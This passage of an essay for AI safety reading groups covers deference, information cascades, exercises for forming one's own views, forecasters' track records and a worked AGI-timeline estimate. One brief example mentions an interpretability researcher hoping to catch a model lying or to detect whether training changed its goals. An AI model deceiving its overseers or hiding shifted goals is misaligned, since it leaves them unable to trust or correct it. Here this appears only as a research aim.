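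Now suppose Ben found nothing and says 50 percent only because Ana does. They have one piece of evidence between them, so the answer stays at 50 percent. In both cases, a listener hears "50 percent" twice and can't tell whether to believe 80 percent or 50 percent.

Averaging the two answers, as Oliver did with the tree, gives 50 percent either way, which is too low if Ben had his own evidence. Oliver avoided this problem because Adam and Beatrice had seen the same things. Emrik, a commenter on Savoie's post, showed that averaging can even move you in the wrong direction. In Emrik's example, you and an equally rational stranger both start at odds of 1 to 6 and find separate evidence. You reach 2 to 1, and the stranger reaches 1 to 2. The stranger's evidence tripled the odds, so you should triple yours to 6 to 1, whereas averaging would lower them.

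The errors grow as more people join in. Carla also starts at 20 percent, but her evidence points the other way, with a likelihood ratio of one quarter, so on her own she would say about 6 percent. She hears 50 percent from both Ana and Ben, doesn't know that Ben copied Ana, and so counts Ana's evidence twice. This brings her up to 50 percent, which is what she tells people. Dev also starts at 20 percent and has no evidence of his own. He hears 50 percent from all three, assumes that each has separate evidence, and arrives at 94 percent. He should have stayed at 20 percent, because Ana's evidence and Carla's cancel out exactly.

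Dev is at the end of an information cascade in which three people's answers rest on very little evidence. Clarke worries that most people's timelines trace back to about ten researchers, which could leave people in Dev's position. Dev could have got the right answer if Carla had said "6 percent on my own evidence" and Ben had admitted that he was following Ana. Lewis also recommends sharing your independent impression, because it is usually more helpful to others than your all-things-considered view. He accepts that if everyone only deferred, nobody would discover anything. So although he thinks your own opinion should hardly affect what you finally believe, he wants people to form opinions and report them.

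When people asked Tsvi Benson-Tilsen in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he gave them a long technical justification. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), he wishes he had said it was mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on it, it seemed interesting and he knew math. He thinks this kind of deference led the field to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build AI as capable as people. Wei Dai, who had criticized Yudkowsky's strategy at the time, objected that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have become an expert on these questions first. Benson-Tilsen answered that each question would take at least a career to master, and that he certainly couldn't have done it when he was just starting out. He recommends saying openly whom you are deferring to, so that critics can argue with that person instead of with a vague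 consensus.

### Believing someone and going along with them

*Deferring* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of deferring that students can easily confuse. Epistemic deferring is trusting someone who knows better. Deferring to authority is going along with someone because you agreed to or because people expect it. For example, someone helping a friend cook dinner defers to authority when they cut the carrots the way the friend wants, even if they think another way is better.

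Deferring to an expert's judgment fails if you choose the wrong expert, but it can also fail with the right one if you and the expert can't tell each other enough. Aditi might make better decisions than Sarah and still give her bad advice, if Sarah can't explain her whole situation or Aditi can't explain everything a good decision involves. The problem is worse if Sarah only guesses from an article what Aditi would say. A student who asks a famous researcher for career advice in the coffee line at a conference has much the same problem.

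A borrowed opinion is also hard to update because, as *Dangers of deference* (2022) points out, it comes without the details that produced it. If Ruth had copied her facilitator's estimate of five years, she wouldn't know whether a new research result should change it to four or to six. She would also have less reason to read about the result, since she planned to defer anyway.

Deferring to authority fails when you would be better off leaving the arrangement, or when you start to believe something you only agreed to act on. For example, a group might plan its year as though powerful AI were five years away because it has to assume something, and a facilitator who repeats this every week may well believe it by spring. Cotton-Barratt still thinks people in EA are too reluctant to ask others to defer to authority. Large projects need people who will follow a plan they aren't convinced by. If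 leaders won't ask for that openly, he expects people to use social pressure to make everyone share the same beliefs instead, which coordinates them less well and harms their thinking more. By this reasoning, an organizer can ask facilitators to teach the agreed readings and tell them they are free to disagree with every one.

Deferring can help people learn, especially at the start. Cotton-Barratt recommends it to beginners in any area with something like agreed measures of progress, such as a subfield of chemistry or riding a unicycle. Ideally, the beginner assumes the teacher is right but is intensely curious about why. He says he is more confused about the right advice for areas without such measures, including the question of which causes matter most. AI safety contains both kinds of question. A student who follows a tutorial on training a neural network can soon see whether the network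 learns, but neither the student nor the expert who made an estimate of the chance of catastrophe can check it that way.

### Experience and roles

Savoie proposed that people should defer less as they learn more. For example, "trust your mechanic" is better advice for a driver who has never looked under the hood than for someone who has spent thousands of hours working on cars. He also included a table with examples for four levels of experience in EA.

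| Experience | Defer on | Investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Low: has read one book and spent about an hour a week or less, for under a year | Which specific charities are best? | Is GiveWell the best charity evaluator? |
| Medium: has read three books and spent one or two years in a local group | Which unfamiliar causes are worth considering? | Which cause is best to focus on? |

Even a beginner can investigate whether an adviser deserves trust. For Savoie, investigating GiveWell means reading some of its work, checking a few of its assumptions, and looking up its critics and competitors. Asking the group's leader whether GiveWell is any good would just be deferring again. He didn't expect the table to be perfectly accurate or to apply to everything, but a new member of an AI safety group could do something similar with a forecast by finding out who made it and who disputes it.

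Savoie also replied to Schubert, citing two organizations as evidence that ignoring advice can turn out well. More experienced people had recommended against both his own organization, Charity Entrepreneurship, and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to EA causes. FTX collapsed five months after Savoie's reply, and a jury later convicted its founder of fraud, so that example now supports the people who advised against it.

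Emrik thinks that how much to defer depends on the role you want to play in a community, as well as on your experience. In comments on Cotton-Barratt's and Savoie's posts, Emrik described three roles. Decision-makers allocate money or work, so they need accurate beliefs and should take other people's opinions into account whenever those people may be better informed. Experts form opinions for others to rely on, so they should be very reluctant to adopt even another expert's opinion, because people who consult both would then count the same evidence twice. Explorers look for ideas that everyone else has missed. They should avoid thinking like everyone else, even if this makes them wrong more often, because only one explorer needs to find the answer.

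One person can play all of these roles in a week. When Ruth chooses between a doctorate and a job, she is a decision-maker and should use her all-things-considered view. When her reading group asks each member for their timelines, she is closer to an expert and should give her independent impression. When she picks an odd topic for a summer project, she is an explorer and doesn't need to think it is the one most likely to succeed.

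### What remains in dispute

Schubert and Savoie disagree much less once belief, action and learning are considered separately. Savoie agrees that you should give your own beliefs no more weight than those of people equally well placed to judge, but he and Schubert disagree about who those people are. Schubert thinks that when smart people have thought about a question at length, a critic who has spent much less time on it is unlikely to be right. Savoie thinks that hours of thought are weaker evidence than they look, because a research institute hires people who already lean toward its views. He also thinks deference makes less sense on questions of value, such as how much animals matter, which further research does less to settle.

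They disagree about how often it is worth acting on a view that is probably wrong. Shah's case for letting Bob follow his own idea depends on Bob being able to do little with Alice's, so it would be much weaker for a student with a good mentor. They also differ on how much time to spend on learning. Nanda suggests perhaps 10 percent in the long run and more before a big career decision, while Savoie wants anyone who chooses a career mainly for its impact to research the options properly first.

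All of this works only if people can act on one view while believing another. Emrik doubts that they can keep their independent impressions separate for long. Lewis suspects that most people couldn't bear to spend their lives on an idea they expect to fail, and that researchers who make great discoveries may need to be overconfident. If so, a newcomer who picks one of Nanda's ten researchers at random may sincerely believe in that researcher's program a year later, and will then tell the next newcomer that they believe in it.

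## How can a student build a view, and whom should they trust on the rest?

Writing down both your own views and the ones you've borrowed makes it easier to keep them apart, and most of the exercises Neel Nanda recommends involve writing. In *Concrete Advice for Forming Inside Views on AI Safety*, Nanda (2022) calls the basic technique "zooming in". You take a claim such as "it is valuable to work on reducing the risk from AI", set a timer for five minutes, and split it into smaller claims that would together make it true, then split those too. Each smaller claim starts as a black box, much like a "sorry" in Shlegeris's method. Nanda thinks nobody ever opens all the boxes, so he tells students to aim for progress and not to treat the remaining ones as a failure.

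### Understanding a view, then attacking it

Nanda wants students to understand a view before they judge it, because he finds it extremely hard to do both at once. People accept an argument because it feels obvious, or reject a strange one before they have seen its merits. So a student who meets a researcher should first try to state the researcher's view in a form the researcher accepts. The student can ask why, concretely, the researcher's work makes a catastrophe less likely, repeat the answer in their own words, and ask what is wrong or missing.

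Suppose the researcher studies the inner workings of neural networks. The student says, "So you want to read a model's thoughts and catch it lying." The researcher replies that she doubts anyone will read individual thoughts reliably, but she hopes to detect whether training has changed a model's goals. The student revises the summary, and they repeat this until she has nothing left to correct. Correcting a bad summary is easier for her than giving a lecture. The student also discovers which steps they had been taking on trust, because saying something you don't understand aloud is awkward. Anyone who finds this too fast can write up the conversation afterward and send it to her for comments.

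Next, the student looks for cruxes. Nanda suggests asking researchers where they disagree most with their colleagues and why they aren't working on a rival project. Some will answer that they enjoy their own project or are good at it, which is a fine reason for them to do it but isn't evidence that it matters most.

To look for flaws in a view, Nanda recommends setting a timer for an hour and writing out, in a blank document, the case that AI safety is the most important problem to work on. A student who runs out of things to write after 20 minutes can go back to whatever feels confusing or dodgy and write down every counterargument they can think of. For a single claim, five minutes is enough to list as many objections as possible, including weak ones, and then pick out the good ones. *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety (Without Stress!)*, a set of workshop slides that closely matches Nanda's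 posts, applies this exercise to the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, would by default want to cause a catastrophe. One objection is that companies have no economic reason to build a dangerous system, and another is that AGI might not be the kind of thing that wants anything.

Nanda also tells students not to shut themselves away to think. He suggests they spend ten hours on a piece of research, write it up and see what critics say. Rohin Shah did roughly the opposite, forming his views over months alone in his room, where he read and thought, and in some conversations with other graduate students. He considered the research he did in that period mostly irrelevant to those views. He pointed out that work on a topic teaches you about that topic, but nobody can run experiments on an AGI. The two men are partly talking about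 different questions. Ten hours of training small models will teach a student something about how models fail, but almost nothing about when AI will be able to do most jobs.

These exercises fit easily into the 10 percent of working time that Nanda suggests, which is four hours in a 40-hour week.

### From "people say 2033" to an estimate

Imagine Marek, a second-year economics student, who tells his reading group that AGI will arrive in 2033. When the facilitator asks why, he says that people say so. He looks up who said it and finds a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in AI safety and neighboring fields. Respondents gave the year by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive, and the median answer was 2033. Marek had remembered the year but presented it as a firm prediction, when the median respondent gave only even odds of AGI by then.

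The organizers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone was using it for that. Marek keeps this definition so that he can compare his answer with theirs, then looks at the question in more detail. The slides split the claim that AGI will arrive within 50 years into three: a good enough language model would be as intelligent as a person, current methods will keep improving with more computing power and data, and there will be enough computing power by 2070. Marek, who has spent two summers moving furniture, notices that none of these covers physical jobs. He settles on two questions of his own: when AI will be able to do nearly all the work people do at a computer, and how many more years robots will need to do most of the rest.

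On the first, he has seen charts of AI completing longer and longer software tasks. He gives 30 percent to 2029, 40 percent to 2033 and 30 percent to 2045, using three dates to represent a whole range. On the second, he gives equal odds to three years, if AI speeds up robotics too, and ten years, if hardware takes as long as usual. Combining the three dates with these two possibilities gives six cases.

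| Computer work | Robots 3 years later | Robots 10 years later |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 (30%) | 2032 (15%) | 2039 (15%) |
| 2033 (40%) | 2036 (20%) | 2043 (20%) |
| 2045 (30%) | 2048 (15%) | 2055 (15%) |

He adds up the cases in order of date to get his independent impression, which is only 15 percent by the end of 2033 and reaches 50 percent in 2039.

The numbers are rough, but Marek can now see what they depend on. If he raises the chance of 2029 for computer work to 50 percent and cuts the other two dates to 30 and 20 percent, his even-odds year is still 2039. It moves to 2036 if he becomes sure that robots will take three years, and to 2043 if he becomes sure they will take ten. His crux is therefore robots, but he has spent the whole term reading about language models. One of the 59 leaders commented that physical jobs added only one to three years to their own estimate. If Marek finds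 out why and is convinced, his independent impression should change.

### Feedback and track records

Marek has spent one afternoon on this, so before he plans anything around 2039, he should give weight to people who know more. Nanda warns against choosing them by charisma, status or credentials, and asks whether a person would find out if they were wrong. Nanda is more comfortable disagreeing with moral philosophers than with mathematicians, because mathematicians usually learn when a proof fails, while philosophers get much less correction from the world. Whom to trust also depends on the subject. Nanda would trust a Cambridge mathematics professor about mathematics but not about how to teach it to undergraduates, because the professor has probably never tested other ways of teaching.

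By this standard, a prediction about next year's test scores deserves more trust than a prediction about the end of the world, even when both come from the same person. A person's past forecasts can also help a student decide how much to trust them. In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had criticized the classic arguments for AI risk, published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Eliezer Yudkowsky had recently written that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Yudkowsky had probably thought about the subject for longer than anyone else, and Garfinkel worried that Yudkowsky's confidence frightened newcomers more than his arguments did.

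Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's old predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate, he pictured a few programmers in a basement writing a world-changing AI that needed little computing power, whereas progress since then has taken enormous amounts of computing power and data. Garfinkel concluded that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than the estimate of any other smart person who has studied the question at length. He acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the examples. He later conceded that he had done little to weigh them against Yudkowsky's experience, but he still thought people should discuss the track records of influential thinkers in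 public.

Richard Ngo, who had also argued with Shlegeris in 2020, downvoted the post. He replied that researchers without embarrassing forecasts had mostly made no big claims, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He agreed that there was a good case that Yudkowsky is overconfident. But he thought that the main use of deferring to someone like this is to learn which ideas to take seriously, and calibration is a poor guide to that. (Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time.)

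Ngo (2022), in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, shows how combining advisers' estimates one question at a time can go wrong. Suppose one adviser thinks you would very likely get into MIT but would regret going, and another thinks you have almost no chance but would be happy there. If you average their answers to each question, you get a fair chance of something fairly good, so you put a lot of work into the application, even though each adviser would have told you not to bother. Ngo would rather ask each of them what to do and combine the advice. When judging advisers by their predictions, he gives more credit for being original and right about the direction than for precise probabilities.

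Garfinkel answered that a person can be an unusually original thinker without having unusually reliable probabilities, and that it matters whether the risk of everyone dying soon is 5 percent or 99 percent. Shah gave the example of preventing a pandemic that could end humanity. If AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, that work makes a difference in only one future in 10,000, but if the figure is 50 percent, it makes a difference in half of them. Ngo objected that nobody should adopt Yudkowsky's figures without adjusting them, and that correcting for Yudkowsky's overconfidence would change his advice less than Shah supposed. Ngo's point is a good reason for Marek to read Yudkowsky this month. But if Marek is deciding whether to leave university, he needs probabilities, and someone who is often too certain is a bad source for them.

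### Who has been right lately

Over the past 18 months, cautious AI forecasts have done worse than bold ones, in contrast to Garfinkel's examples. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups and found that superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18.

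The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and he had given that only a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. In August 2025, he had also predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 percent by September.

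Marek shouldn't conclude that the boldest forecaster is always the best. After eighteen months of fast progress, anyone who habitually says "sooner" will look more accurate than they are. Todd was also grading his own work, though he reports his misses freely. The forecasts were mostly about test scores and revenue. Most forecasters expected little effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd counts them right. None of the results he gives concerns robots, the topic on which Marek most needs help.

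### What 59 leaders believe

The leaders disagree too much for Marek to just copy their views. Half of them gave a year between 2031 and 2036 for when AGI has even odds of having arrived, and the full range ran from 2027 to 2045. They disagreed far more about the danger. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 had a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and the full range from 5 to 95. Some of the spread comes from the question's wording, since a few respondents didn't count a future in which AI is in charge but human values survive as disempowerment.

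The respondents were also a selected group. They were attending a small summit for leaders who work on existential risk, and the results include only those who agreed to share their answers. Commenters pointed out that people who doubt the danger seldom become AI safety leaders, and that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to enter the field. One critic added that the organizers had invited people partly for holding similar views and recommended essays by some of the most central among them before polling everyone. An organizer replied that attendees' votes soon decided which essays were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. This eases the concern about the essays but not the one about the invitations. AI researchers in general have given much later dates. One commenter read the graph from a large 2023 survey as showing that the middle half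 of researchers gave full automation a 50% chance by dates ranging from about 2045 to beyond 2120.

Marek now works out his all-things-considered view of the chance of AGI by the end of 2033. His own figure is 15 percent, and the typical leader's is 50 percent. He guesses 10 percent for the typical AI researcher, who was answering a stricter question. He first gives himself a fifth of the weight and each of the other groups two fifths, which comes to 27 percent. Then he remembers how far off the researchers were about mathematics and moves half of their weight to the leaders, which raises the result to 35 percent. He doesn't give the leaders more weight than that, because they are selected for concern and may have formed their views by talking to one another.

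He still takes several things on trust:

- that progress on software tasks carries over to other computer work (from his facilitator);
- that AI could speed up robotics enough to make three years realistic (from an essay on the reading list);
- that the leaders know something about robots that he doesn't;
- that Todd picked a fair set of forecasts to score.

At the next meeting he says, "I'd say 15 percent by the end of 2033 on my own reasoning, and 35 percent once I count other people's views, mostly those of the leaders in that survey." Because he names them, as Clarke recommends, the others can avoid counting the same survey twice.

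### What organizers can do

Marek's facilitator helped by asking him why. Following a list of ideas that circulated among organizers in August 2023 would make such questions routine. The list suggests reading the texts during the meeting, because people who only skim them may leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. This would suit Georgia Tech, where many students stopped doing the reading. A facilitator can open by asking someone to summarize the argument, then check whether members can argue strongly for and against it. Organizers should invite and explore disagreement, but also push back on bad objections. They shouldn't go into conversations aiming to persuade. When they quote a survey of experts, they should say how widely the experts differ.

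The list includes objections to itself. People may be able to do useful work without knowing why AI safety matters, and Nanda thinks so too. Students who examine every argument may end up confused and do nothing. Groups might already reason well enough, or have better uses for the time. Because researchers disagree so much, an organizer can easily mistake a different starting assumption for bad reasoning. The risk that students end up confused and do nothing is the most worrying for a group, given Nanda's experience as a student. But an organizer can ask for a summary and two counterarguments without suggesting that anyone has to settle the whole question.

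These practices take little effort and address problems that former members describe. But nobody appears to have published a trial of them, and no one has shown that they help students defer less or reason better.

### If time is short

Some organizers think groups no longer have time for slow training. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025) advises them to prioritize graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a difference within two or three years, to run selective programs, and to protect the time of anyone already doing valuable research. A commenter questioned the preference for graduate students, arguing that people with little experience in AI safety have often produced some of the best work.

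The strategy relies heavily on deference. It cites two respected forecasters to show that timelines are getting shorter. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do 99 percent of fully remote jobs was 2027. Ajeya Cotra had written that AI was improving almost twice as fast as she expected on tasks that take experts several hours. But the strategy also mentions that Cotra was by then deferring on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood, two organizations that work hands-on with the newest models. An organizer who follows the strategy because of Cotra is therefore trusting engineers they have probably never heard of. Kokotajlo's estimate has also moved. In 2026, his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks was 2030, and he left at least a 10 percent chance that it comes after 2050.

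Georgia Tech's group planned to spend less time teaching new undergraduates. In reply, the Chicago organizer who doubted short timelines defended slower training. The organizer thought a first research project could bring a beginner about a year closer to a job at an AI safety organization, but that the whole path would still take three years or more. That is too slow if powerful AI arrives in 2027. But student groups can achieve much more if it arrives in five years or later, so the organizer thought it made sense to plan for that case. Georgia Tech's group replied that fewer than 5 percent of the new undergraduates who came to it for research had no exposure to technical research, and that it would rather help people get a first publication in AI safety.

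Short timelines are a good reason not to spend months building a view alone, but a weaker reason to skip Nanda's exercises, which take about two working days, including the ten hours of research. Students also need some view of timelines to decide how much to hurry. If Marek expects to finish a doctorate in 2033, his all-things-considered view implies about a 65 percent chance of finishing before AGI. If he had adopted Kokotajlo's old median of 2027, he would hardly consider starting one. Even the short-timelines strategy calls for groups to train successors and write down their passwords, partly because timelines could turn out to be longer.
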